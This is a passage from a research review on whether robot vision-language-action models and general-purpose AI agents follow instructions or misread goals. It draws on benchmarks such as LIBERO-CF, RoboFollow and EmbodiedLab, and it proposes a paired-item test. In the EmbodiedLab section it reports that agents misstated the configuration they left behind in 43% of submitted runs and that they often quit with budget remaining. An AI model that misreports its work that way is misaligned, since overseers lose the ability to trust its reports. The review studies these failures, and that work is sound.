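Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. According to *When Does Language Matter?* (2026), the Spatial suite varies the layout, the Object suite varies the objects, and the Long suite combines several kinds of change in longer tasks. The Goal suite keeps the objects and layout fixed and changes only what the robot has to do.

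Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, calculated how much uncertainty about the task remains once the scene is known. With equal numbers of demonstrations for every task, this scene entropy is

H = Σ (Kₛ / K) log₂ Kₛ

where Kₛ is the number of tasks that share scene s and K is the total number of tasks. LIBERO scores 0.88 bits. The Goal suite alone contributes (10/40) × log₂ 10 ≈ 0.83 bits, so in the other three suites the picture almost always gives the task away.

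### New instructions in old scenes

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three VLAs on the standard LIBERO tasks without any instruction. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | With instructions | Without: Spatial | Without: Object | Without: Goal | Without: Long | Without: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
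| π0 | 94.2 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT did as well on the Object suite without the instruction as with it. Its score on the Goal suite fell to 10% without the instruction, which is what a robot would score if it always did the same one of the ten tasks. The older π0 relied on the instruction much more than the other two models.

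A missing instruction is an odd input, and a robot that responds by doing its usual task isn't making much of a mistake. Fang and colleagues therefore built LIBERO-CF, which has 50 tasks that pair familiar scenes with counterfactual instructions. These ask for something feasible that the model didn't practise in that scene, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background. The benchmark records whether the gripper touches the named object and whether the robot completes the task. It also records both for the task the model practised in that scene. The table gives averages over the four suites, in per cent.

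| Model | Touches named object | Completes named task | Touches old target | Completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

The 13.2% for π0.5 understates how often the words had an effect. The model completed the named task in about 43% of the trials where it touched the named object, but it completed the old task in about 93% of the trials where it touched the old target. Some of the failures therefore come from difficulty with unpractised movements, and the share of trials in which the robot touched the named object, 30.8%, better measures how often it heeded the instruction.

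A second laboratory has reproduced the success rate. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reran three of the four suites and measured 12.3% for π0.5. Fang and colleagues' figures for those suites average 12.4%.

A robot asked for the cream cheese might take the bowl because it has not learned the name, does not recognise the cheese in the image, or cannot grasp it. To separate these causes from a tendency to repeat the old task, Fang and colleagues removed the old target from the scene and repeated the instructions of the Spatial suite.

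| Model | Touches named object, old target present | Old target removed | Completes named task, old target present | Old target removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 | 31.9 | 1.1 | 14.4 |
| π0 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 34.4 | 51.1 |
| π0.5 | 39.3 | 68.5 | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| Average | 39.0 | 64.4 | 20.0 | 40.0 |

Removing the bowl, the old target, doubled average success from 20.0% to 40.0%. The instruction, the cheese and the required movement stayed the same, so a model that didn't know the word for cheese or couldn't grip the cheese should have kept failing. The bowl's presence therefore caused a large share of the failures.

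This is good evidence about the cause, but a robot that ignores the instruction might also improve. With the object it usually picks gone, it might reach for its next most likely choice, which will sometimes be the right one. Repeating the test with a blank instruction would show how much of the gain comes from this. Most trials still failed after the removal, so the robot's tendency to repeat the old task is only part of the problem.

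### When rewording changes little

An earlier paper, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also found a sign that these models ignore instructions. It tested ten models while varying seven conditions, including the camera angle, lighting, layout and wording of the instruction. Rewording the instruction lowered the success rate by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second smallest drop of the seven. For OpenVLA-OFT, the drop was only 15.6 points.

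They considered whether the model understood language well enough to cope with new wording, picked out a few keywords, or hardly used the instruction at all. They thought the keyword explanation unlikely because some of the rewordings replaced the keywords, and performance still barely fell.

Two further tests counted against good understanding. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well as before on the Object suite. When the researchers changed the target, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce in the same scene, success fell almost to zero and the robot tended to go for the original object. (They report a significant drop without words only on Long, whereas Fang and colleagues found the collapse on Goal. Goal is where one would expect it, because its ten tasks share a scene.)

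Fei and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely fits OpenVLA-OFT but is too strong for some of the other models. Rewording the instructions lowered π0's score by 33.2 points and the original OpenVLA's by 49.7, which could not have happened if those models ignored the words completely.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO's test tasks repeat the training tasks with slight changes in where the objects start. In their examples, a model reached for the salad dressing in nearly the same way whether the instruction was to pick it up, "xxx" or a string of random letters. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup, and when they removed the dressing, it grasped at the air. These last two examples are more worrying because the instruction was clear and the scene no longer matched it. No response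 to "xxx" is correct except perhaps doing nothing, which the training demonstrations probably didn't include.

Measures of how well models handle reworded instructions also give conflicting results. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer robot models on the reworded instructions from LIBERO-Plus and on a separate set, LIBERO-Para. Two of the six, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, are also built on models that predict video.

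| Model | LIBERO-Plus, reworded (%) | LIBERO-Para (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| Cosmos Policy | 89.1 | 70.5 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 89.0 | 75.7 |
| π0.5 | 86.0 | 71.3 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 83.9 | 74.3 |
| FastWAM | 67.0 | 51.2 |

The rank correlation between the columns is 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order. With only six models, this is a rough description at best. Cosmos Policy falls from second place to fifth, although it leads Xiaomi's model by only 0.05 points in the first column. On the standard tasks, the six models score within 1.6 points of each other.

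LIBERO-Para is harder for all six, which may be due to its make-up. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 2,963 of its 4,092 cases change the words for both the action and the object. That study trains its models on the Goal suite before testing them on LIBERO-Para, which suggests that the paraphrases come from Goal. If so, a robot needs the words to know which of ten tasks to do. In a scene with only one practised task, a robot that ignores language would get a perfect score on any paraphrase.

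A paraphrase test can show that a robot follows instructions only if the scene leaves more than one task possible. Otherwise, a robot could ignore the instruction and still pass. *Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, avoids this problem by starting the same traffic scene twice, each time with a different request. Both requests are feasible but they exclude each other, so a car that does the same thing both times can't pass both tests.

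### Neglect and misunderstanding

A robot that misunderstands "the red cup" might bring an orange one, but it would do something else if asked for the blue cup, whereas a robot that ignores the instruction would bring the same cup both times. OpenVLA-OFT mostly ignores the instruction. The π models are harder to classify, because changing the instruction does change their behavior.

Zhang and colleagues asked six vision-language-action models (VLAs) for a different object in a familiar scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT and two others went where the scene's original task would have taken them. The three π models responded to the instruction, but mostly by going to where the newly requested object had been in training, even though it was now somewhere else.

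*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in 381 trials of π0.5 with altered scenes or instructions. In 52% of them the robot repeated the original task, and in another 15% it carried out a different task from its training. In 27% it did what the change required, or nearly did. Only 4% produced no coherent movement.

Poor vision doesn't explain why the robot ignores the instruction. When Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it. When they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm followed the wrong object to its shifted position in all nine trials.

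Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure in π0.5 to a conflict inside the network. The instruction affects the robot's movements through two routes. One is direct, and the other runs through image processing, where the object's name helps the model locate the object. The researchers blocked each route in turn in 200 trials where the target had moved.

| Route blocked | Trials in which the gripper first closed on the moved target |
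|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Through the image | 0 of 200 |
| Direct | 64 of 200 |

This is a causal intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a probe. The model had located the named object at least some of the time, and that information did guide the arm, but the remembered place usually overrode it. Blocking the direct route did almost no harm when the object was in its usual position (199 of 200), because both routes led to the same spot.

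The explanation doesn't hold for every object. When the instruction named the barbecue sauce, the model's attention showed little preference for the right bottle, and neither strengthening the image route nor weakening the direct one helped. In this case the model may have failed to identify which bottle the user meant, although the robot's mistake looks the same as with the soup.

All these robots had cameras and had practised with the same objects they were tested on, but they still often brought about the wrong state, so sensory input is not sufficient for following a goal. These experiments provide hardly any evidence on whether it is necessary, and they also reveal little about text-only models. A VLA can ignore the instruction because the picture alone predicts what the expert did. A text-only model has no picture, and it can't predict the next word very well if it ignores the words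 before it. It may still default to what is typical, such as milk being in the fridge, but that is a separate tendency with a different cause.

Guo and colleagues tested VLAs in scenes where the image alone isn't enough to infer the task. In RoboFollow, up to 16 practised tasks share a scene, which raises the scene entropy to 3.78 bits. They scored intent (whether the robot went for the right object, place or order of steps) separately from execution. After fine-tuning on these scenes, π0.5 averaged 92% on intent for familiar tasks. It scored 15% when the instructions were blank, so it had learned to use the words.

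It had not learned to use them flexibly. When the researchers rearranged the objects, its intent score averaged 56%, and when they kept the layout but recombined familiar words into new instructions, it averaged 38%. Poor execution explains little of this, since intent and execution scores over the whole benchmark were close (55.7% and 53.0%). These errors are closer to misreading a goal than any in LIBERO-CF, although a model that had memorised whole sentences as task labels would also make them.

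### Adding the instructions nobody gave

One remedy is to change the training data so that the robot can't infer the task from the image alone. Collecting new demonstrations is expensive, so CAST, a method from Glossop and colleagues, uses existing recordings. At points where the robot could have done something else, a vision-language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) uses the image to propose another instruction. If the robot turned right towards a hallway, the new instruction might be to go to the door on the left. The model also gives a matching simple command, such as "turn left", and a small separate network that follows only such commands generates the movement. The training set then contains the same image with several instructions and a different movement for each.

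Human judges found about 70% of the counterfactual labels correct, and a common error was a movement that would have ended in a collision. Training on these labels still helped, and the paper reports a 27% gain on 27 navigation tasks with a real wheeled robot. Its trial-by-trial results show a larger gain, with 68 successes in 135 attempts, compared with 23 for a robot trained on the same recordings without counterfactual labels.

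On a robot arm, training with CAST helped when there were distracting objects on the table. With no other objects around, the two versions did about equally well (35 and 32 successes in 60). With distracting objects, the ordinary version fell to 19, while the version trained with CAST got 32 by the scores for individual tasks, or 35 by the printed total. The ordinary robot put the mushroom on the plate in 8 of 10 trials when told to, but never put it in the pot or on the cloth when told to, which is much the same record as a robot that always chose the plate would have.

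CAST varies the instruction while the scene stays the same. Chen and colleagues instead varied the scene so that the same instruction required different movements. On a real arm, with 400 demonstrations for each version, this raised success with objects in new positions from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40. Very few extra examples can make a difference. When Fang and colleagues trained a real arm on 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and none of four alternatives, it completed the alternatives in 3 of 40 trials. Adding two demonstrations of each alternative raised that to 22.

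### Amplifying the words at run time

The other remedy leaves the trained model as it is. Fang and colleagues' counterfactual action guidance computes the robot's next movements twice, once with the instruction (a_cond) and once without it (a_uncond), and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_uncond + ω (a_cond − a_uncond)

With ω = 1 the model behaves as usual, and with ω = 0 the words have no effect. Suppose that without words the gripper would move 10 cm to the right, towards the old target, and that the instruction reduces this to 6 cm. At ω = 1.5, the setting used for π0.5, the movement becomes 10 + 1.5 × (6 − 10) = 4 cm. The gripper would move left only if ω exceeded 2.5. OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the picture, needed a setting of 3. Larger values make the movements less accurate, and raising ω has no effect if the model moves the same way with or without the words.

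The version without words can be the same model given a blank instruction, or a second model trained without instructions. The table shows π0.5's results on LIBERO-CF in per cent.

| π0.5 | Touches named object | Completes named task | Completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| Guidance, blank instruction | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| Guidance, second model | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |

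Guidance with a second model raised task success on a real robot arm by an average of 17.2 percentage points. In simulation, even the best version completed the old task more often than the one the user asked for.

Zhang and colleagues found that the blank-instruction version of guidance lowered π0.5's success on the standard LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. In scenes where objects had swapped places, the robot reached for the alphabet soup in 21 of 50 trials without guidance and 5 of 50 with it. With guidance, it mostly grabbed the butter, which was now in the soup's old place. Amplifying the whole instruction also amplifies the location the model learned to associate with it. Zhang and colleagues' own method strengthens the route through the image and suppresses the direct one. On the Object suite with moved targets, it raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the standard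 tasks fell only to 95.2%.

### The newest robot models

OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 date from 2025, so the best robots may no longer fail in some of these ways. But NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7, released in 2026, shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 in 381 altered trials. It reverted to practised behaviour in 73% of them and did roughly what the change required in 14%.

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026, and *π0.7* (2026) evaluates language following among other abilities. Guo and colleagues note that it reports stronger instruction following with more diverse training data and richer context in the prompt, as CAST and the extra demonstrations would lead one to expect. Physical Intelligence itself describes only "early signs" that the model can follow prompts for new tasks by combining skills it has practised. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested π0.7,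 so it has no score on counterfactual instructions to compare with π0.5's 13.2%. Outsiders may soon be able to measure one, since the company opened a trial service on October 13, 2026 that lets customers run its latest models on their own robots.

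## General-purpose models that direct a robot

Vision-language-action models use a single network to interpret the instruction and move the arm. In the other common design, a general-purpose model decides what to do next, while separate programs handle movement and sometimes perception. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems, in which the model writes a plan in ordinary language or program code and low-level controllers carry it out. Because people can read the plan, they can more easily tell how the model interpreted the instruction.

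### Possible steps and wrong ones

An early example is SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) presented in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. It paired the text-only PaLM with a wheeled robot that had one arm. A language model asked to help with a spill might suggest a vacuum cleaner in a kitchen that has none. SayCan therefore made PaLM choose each step from a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge", and gave every skill a score:

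score = p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ)

The first factor is the probability PaLM gives to the skill's description ℓ as the next step for instruction i. The second is the chance c that the robot will complete the skill from its current state s, which a separate network estimates after training through practice in simulation. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, adds it to the plan and repeats this until it selects "done".

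Suppose a user asks for a snack that isn't an apple, and the kitchen has an apple and a bag of crisps but no granola bars. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

| Next step | PaLM's probability | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the granola bar | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the crisps | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

PaLM alone would send the robot to get a granola bar that isn't there. The feasibility score rules out this step, so the robot brings the apple instead. Bringing the apple is also a mistake, and it is harder to notice than a failed grasp. The feasibility score can't detect this mistake because it measures only whether the robot can pick up an apple.

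Multiplying PaLM's score for an action by the robot's chance of success can lead the robot to choose the wrong object even when PaLM has interpreted the goal correctly. If PaLM scored the crisps at 0.30 and the apple at 0.25, but the robot could pick up the slippery bag of crisps only 60% of the time and the apple 90% of the time, the robot would choose the apple, because its combined score would be 0.225 against 0.18 for the crisps.

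Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human judges accepted 84% of its plans, compared with 67% without the feasibility scores. The gain was largest, from 18% to 64%, on 11 instructions that depended on the current state, such as whether the robot was already holding the can. The robot completed 74% of all 101 instructions.

PaLM caused 65% of the errors. Some were misread goals, such as the request for a snack other than an apple and requests for drinks containing caffeine. In others, the robot brought one object and stopped before fetching the second, which could mean that PaLM misread the request or lost track of the task. Having PaLM briefly explain the request in writing before choosing a step helped with negation, so the model had some of the knowledge it was failing to use.

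### What a picture adds to a written description

SayCan's language model received no images of the kitchen. In *Assessing the Value of Visual Input* (2025), Colan, Davila and Hasegawa tested whether a picture helps a model plan a path. They gave 15 models a written list of the locations of the start, the goal and every obstacle on a square grid, and asked for a complete route. In one condition, the models also received a picture of the grid. The table shows the percentage of valid routes on eight-by-eight grids.

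| Models | Text | Text with a worked example | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 small | 23 | 24 | 18 |
| 4 medium | 20 | 25 | 24 |
| 8 large | 34 | 28 | 33 |

The picture made no clear difference. Each model attempted 20 grids, so the gap between 23% and 18% among the small models is about three grids out of 60. On 20 by 20 grids, no group averaged above 5% in any condition. With a worked example, DeepSeek V3, a text-only model that the benchmark counts as multimodal, solved 60% of the small grids, one of the highest scores.

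The prompts also differed in their instructions. With the picture, the models first had to check the listed obstacles against the image, while with text alone they had to give only the route.

This picture only repeated information already in the text, whereas a robot needs a camera mainly because nobody has written that information down. The benchmark also doesn't test whether models misread goals, because it gave the goal as a pair of coordinates.

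### Finding the way

By 2026, the leading general-purpose models could both interpret camera images and plan. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, tested fourteen of them in simulated buildings, giving each model two commands. One returned the view from a front camera, and the other moved the agent forward, turned it or ended the attempt. The agent had no map or collision reports, and it decided when to look and when it had arrived. The table gives the best model's success rate on 100 episodes of each benchmark, next to that of one human tester using the same commands.

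| Benchmark | Task | Best model | Score | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R-CE | Follow a route description | Claude Fable 5.1 | 83 | 94 |
| RxR-CE | Follow a more detailed description | GPT-6 Astra | 89 | 83 |
| HM3D v1 | Find a kind of object | GPT-6 Astra | 81 | 85 |
| HM3D v2 | Find a kind of object | GPT-6 Astra | 91 | 89 |
| MP3D | Find a kind of object | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69 | 71 |
| HM-EQA | Explore and answer a question | Claude Opus 5.5 | 81 | 87 |

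Zhou and colleagues also sorted the 126 failures of Claude Opus 5.5, using one run of each benchmark.

| Task | Failures | Wrong target, route or room | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a description | 44 | 15 | 15 wrong stopping places, 7 unfinished searches, 7 obstacles |
| Finding an object | 63 | 5 | 39 with the target in view, 16 unfinished searches, 3 others |
| Answering a question | 19 | 6 | 7 disputed answers, 3 visual errors, 3 others |

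The third column comes closest to counting misread goals, and it contains 26 failures, about a fifth of the total. The count is rough because a model sorted the failures and no person checked the results. Some of these failures may also be mistakes of perception.

In seven of the 18 failures on R2R-CE, the agent matched the instruction to the wrong object or opening. For example, one instruction mentioned "the glass info panes", and the agent settled on the first glass display case it saw. It reached the end of the case, faced the doorway it should have taken, turned back and stopped with 444 of its 500 moves unused. The correct alternative was in view at some point in 14 of the 18 failures, so the camera usually captured what the agent needed, though the model may not have recognised it.

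Some of the other failures resulted from how the benchmark was labelled and scored. One agent stopped in front of a television that the annotators had never labelled. Another stopped 3.03 metres from its goal, just over the 3-metre limit. As with the formal household goals, a low score can reflect the annotators' choices as well as the model's understanding.

The researchers also ran 31 trials with Claude Fable 5 on a four-legged robot. The agent succeeded on all four instructions that contained a condition. In one, it worked out that an arithmetic statement was false and went to the yellow tape instead of the purple decoy. It failed both counting tasks. In some doorways, it turned too early and wedged the robot's rear, which extends behind the camera. It had understood where to go in those cases but had poor awareness of the robot's body.

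In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) used an agent that operates ordinary software through screenshots, mouse clicks and key presses. They built programs that displayed a building, a 3D scan or a video on screen, and entered the agent in four competitions at a 2026 computer vision conference, where it came first, second, third and sixth. None of the competitions required it to handle an object.

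Of the four contests, the one it won comes closest to testing goal interpretation. Each task describes an action, such as opening a drawer, and the agent has to mark the part to touch, such as the handle. It scored 25.9 out of 100, and the next best entry scored 21.5. A marked region counts only if it overlaps the correct one enough, so the score doesn't distinguish choosing the wrong part from outlining the right one badly. The scores from the other three contests don't separate misread goals from other errors either.

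### Handling objects

*Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) tested general-purpose models on 100 altered tasks from *LIBERO-PRO*, where robot models kept reaching for the old target. The alterations changed the wording, the objects, the positions or the task itself. GPT-6 Astra completed 92% when it controlled the arm directly, and seven of its eight failures were on long tasks with several stages. It completed all 28 tasks from the Goal suite, where the robot needs the instruction to know what to do, so it can't have permanently misread many of these short instructions. It may have misread some at first and then corrected itself, because the system reported after every action whether the task was complete. It was also slow, averaging 20.5 minutes per task.

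When the agent had to work through ready-made skills, many of them vision-language-action models, its success fell to 61%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 11% to 63% with the same kind of skills. It completed 92% of the tasks with new wording and 84% of those with changed objects, but only 40% when the task changed and 36% when objects swapped places. This pattern would be expected if the planner passed the right instruction to a skill that did not follow it. A different set of skills raised both low scores to 80%, so the problem is avoidable.

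*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is harder because the agent has to find an answer by experiment. Its simulated laboratory has 35 experiments, such as measuring the stiffness of a spring or the concentration of an acid. The agent receives the goal but no procedure. It operates the equipment with a robot arm, reads the instruments through cameras and submits one answer. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the seven agents, succeeding on 41.4% of the tasks, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 35.7%.

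Mistakes in operating the equipment were the leading cause of failure for every agent, causing 62 to 80% of failed runs. For the four weaker agents, most of these mistakes were contact problems, such as a grasp that slipped or a part that tipped over. Contact problems accounted for only 19 to 28% of the three strongest agents' failures, which more often involved collisions or parts left in the wrong place.

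Gao and colleagues then took over parts of the work on five of the experiments. The work in the last row of the table covers 27 experiments and involves no equipment.

| What the agent still had to do | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Operate the equipment and read the instruments | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Choose the method and read the instruments | 90% | 80% | 70% |
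| Read the instruments | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Calculate the answer from written readings | 96% | 96% | 100% |

The third row is good evidence that misread goals were rare here. The agents received the same goal description as in the first row, and they usually met the goal once something else moved the equipment. The remaining failures came from blurred images, misread positions and uncorrected heat loss. But a goal such as "measure this resistance" needs little interpretation, so the result doesn't carry over to goals such as "put the pan where the child can't reach it".

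Five of the 35 experiments have more open-ended goals, because the agent is asked for the best result the equipment allows, such as the strongest bridge. In 80% of these runs, the agent measured at most one design. Handling problems explain many of these cases, since in 66% of the runs the agent never managed to measure a design of its own. But agents also gave up early: of the unsuccessful runs that they ended themselves, 51% had more than a third of the budget left. An agent that stops after one bridge may have taken "the strongest bridge" to mean "a bridge that holds", or it may equally have understood the goal and not persisted. Asking the agent at the start what would count as finished could help to distinguish these explanations. Its final report is less useful, since agents misstated the configuration they had left behind in 43% of submitted runs.

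### Asking when the instruction is unclear

A planner can sometimes detect when it might misread an instruction. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that compares several possible next steps and asks the user when more than one remains plausible. In the paper's example, the user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

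The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E for "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability. These probabilities can be badly wrong, so KnowNo doesn't take them at face value. It uses a set of practice scenarios in which the researchers know what the user wants. For each one, it calculates

κ = 1 − (probability the model gave to the correct option)

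A high κ means the model gave the correct option a low probability. With N practice scenarios and an accepted error rate of ε, KnowNo sorts the values of κ from low to high and uses the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the cut-off q. In a new scenario, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If only one option is left, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

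With 400 scenarios and an error rate of 15%, the cut-off is the 341st-lowest value. Suppose this is 0.8. KnowNo then keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal one 0.3, KnowNo keeps both and the robot asks which one the user means. If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and the model gave it 0.95, the robot would go ahead without asking.

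The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranking. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the practice ones, its κ is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 401 values. The chance that it is no higher than the cut-off is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%, and in those cases the correct option is among the ones that KnowNo keeps. (Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cut-off, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of possible practice sets.)

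The method was tested on a robot in an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%. The planner chose correctly in 87% of trials when it could ask for help, compared with 62% when it never asked. It asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method, which adds options until their total probability reaches a set level, needed help in 81% of trials to do equally well. GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased towards certain answer letters, also reached 87%, but it asked for help in 86% of trials. A poorly calibrated model can therefore keep the guarantee by asking for help more often.

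The guarantee assumes that the description of the scene is correct, that the person answers truthfully and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks. The 85% is an average over the kinds of scenario in the practice set, so a robot could meet it while misreading every instruction of some rare kind. The guarantee no longer applies in a home that differs from the practice scenarios.

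Later work has applied similar ideas to other decisions. *Explore until Confident* (2024) uses calibrated confidence to decide when a robot has seen enough to answer a question about a building. In DialNav, one of the four competitions that Aggarwal and Welleck entered, the agent can question a guide who knows the destination. Their agent chose its own questions and reached the destination in 65% of episodes.

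The navigation agents that Zhou and colleagues tested had nobody to ask. In 15 of its 18 failures on R2R-CE, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped even though it wrote in its closing message that it couldn't confirm it had arrived. In one of these, it wrote that it had never seen the bathroom it was looking for. Such doubt would be a good reason to ask the user, provided that the agent doesn't express it just as often after succeeding, which an analysis of failures alone can't show.

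Whether the robot asks for help also depends on the model generating the right alternatives. KnowNo compares next steps, so it can miss a difference that appears only later. "Put the pan on the counter" may be the best option whether or not the model has accounted for the handle. If the model doesn't account for the child climbing on a chair, all its options may leave the pan within reach, and it may give one of them a probability of 0.95. Option E is meant for such cases, but the model has to infer that something may be missing before it gives E much weight.

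## A test that isolates misread goals

Tests that use formal goals don't require sight or movement, but their scores depend heavily on the annotators' habits. Counterfactual instructions show whether a robot uses the words in an instruction, but a robot can use the words and still misread them. A single test could combine these designs to offset each one's weakness, and researchers have already built most of the parts.

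### Pairs that differ in one condition

The test consists of pairs, most of which keep the scene the same and change one physical condition in the instruction, such as whether the cup goes to the left or the right of the box. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,512 pairs like this to test whether models recognise unsafe instructions. In one scene, lighting a scented candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill near the curtains is not. A pair counts only if the model judges both instructions correctly, so a model that ignores the instruction scores zero.

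On average, thirteen vision-language models judged both instructions in a pair correctly 24.1% of the time. Random guessing would average 25%, but the models weren't guessing. They gave both instructions the same verdict in 70% of pairs, usually "safe". When the verdicts differed, both were correct four times out of five. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old.

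Pairs about goals must also have no single end state that satisfies both instructions. "Put the chicken on the plate" and "put the chicken on the bare table" meet this requirement. "Close the gate" and "latch the gate" don't, because a robot that always latches the gate passes both. Changing the first to "close the gate but leave it unlatched" fixes this.

Conditions that people leave unsaid have no words to change, so a pair that tests them keeps the instruction the same and changes one fact about the scene. Suppose a child can reach 110 cm from the floor, the shelves are at 90, 140 and 190 cm, and the user wants the hot pan on the lowest shelf the child can't reach. The pan belongs at 140 cm. If the room also has a chair with a 45 cm seat, the child can reach 155 cm, so the pan belongs at 190 cm. A model that overlooks climbing will choose the same shelf both times.

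### Agreeing on the end states

Several people then look at each scene and instruction and sort a set of possible end states into acceptable and unacceptable. They do this before anyone runs a model, so that no model's answer can influence theirs. Existing benchmarks don't always separate the models being tested from those that help build the test. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark of robots' safety decisions, used GPT-6 Astra to help check the reference answers and then tested the same model on them. Lu and colleagues left three Google models out of their rankings because models from the same family had helped to generate the items.

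People will disagree about the right answer to some test items. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) had five people answer each question about possible injuries and dropped the items with little agreement. In *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2025) rejected any scenario on which their two experts disagreed. Dropping disputed items produces a clean answer key, but it also removes unclear instructions, which a robot is presumably most likely to misread. A better test would keep them as a separate group in which the right response is to ask the user.

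A second group of people then takes the finished test, and their score is a practical ceiling. When three more experts relabelled 320 of the examples from Cui and colleagues, their majority verdict matched the reference answer in 94.0% of single-image cases and 91.7% of cases with a series of images. A model that disagrees with the reference answer on one item in twenty may therefore be doing as well as people.

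### Three outputs and two inputs

For each item, the model chooses between two end states, writes a formal goal and, if it controls a robot, carries out the instruction.

Choosing requires no special notation, but the options can reveal the answer. A picture of a pan with its handle sticking out over the edge may remind the model that the handle matters. Writing a formal goal avoids this problem because the model sees no options. The experimenter can score the goal without relying on one reference answer by checking it against end states that people have already sorted. The goal passes if every acceptable end state satisfies it and no unacceptable one does. A harmless extra condition doesn't affect the result, but a goal that requires an open freezer fails because it rules out kitchens that people judged acceptable.

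The executed result is the hardest to interpret by itself, which is why Wang and colleagues declined to sort their robots' failures by cause. That result is more informative when the same model has also chosen an end state and written a goal for the same item.

The test also varies the input, giving the model either the exact state of the scene in words or a camera view. Lu and colleagues used only images, so the cause of many errors is unclear. In 78% of the missed hazards, the model's explanation didn't mention the decisive thing in the scene, which would be the curtains in the candle example. The model may not have detected the curtains, or may have detected them without connecting them to the candle. A written version of the same scene would distinguish between these explanations.

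Jindal and colleagues found that GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 percentage points lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. But the written and filmed scenarios came from separate sets, so some of the gap may reflect harder scenarios rather than poor visual perception.

### Finding models that match

A test of whether missing senses cause misread goals has to compare models that differ only in sensory training. The closest available match is a text-only model and the vision-language model built on it, like the pairs Yang and colleagues tested.

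Even these pairs differ in more than images, because the vision-language model has also seen captions and questions about the pictures. A fairer comparison would train another copy of the text-only model on the same captions and questions without the pictures. However, some questions, such as what colour the cup is, can't be answered without the picture, so that copy would learn to guess. Replacing each picture with a written description would prevent this, but then the two models would no longer be trained on the same text.

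Some mismatch is therefore unavoidable. Each comparison also needs several training runs, because runs on identical data can produce slightly different models. A university lab could probably do this with models of a few billion parameters, though small models may fail for reasons that don't apply to large ones.

### Floors and edits

A program that only compares words may also pass some items, for example by choosing the end state whose description shares the most words with the instruction. Its score is the floor in Garg's sense. Describing the end states by coordinates lowers the floor because it leaves few words to match.

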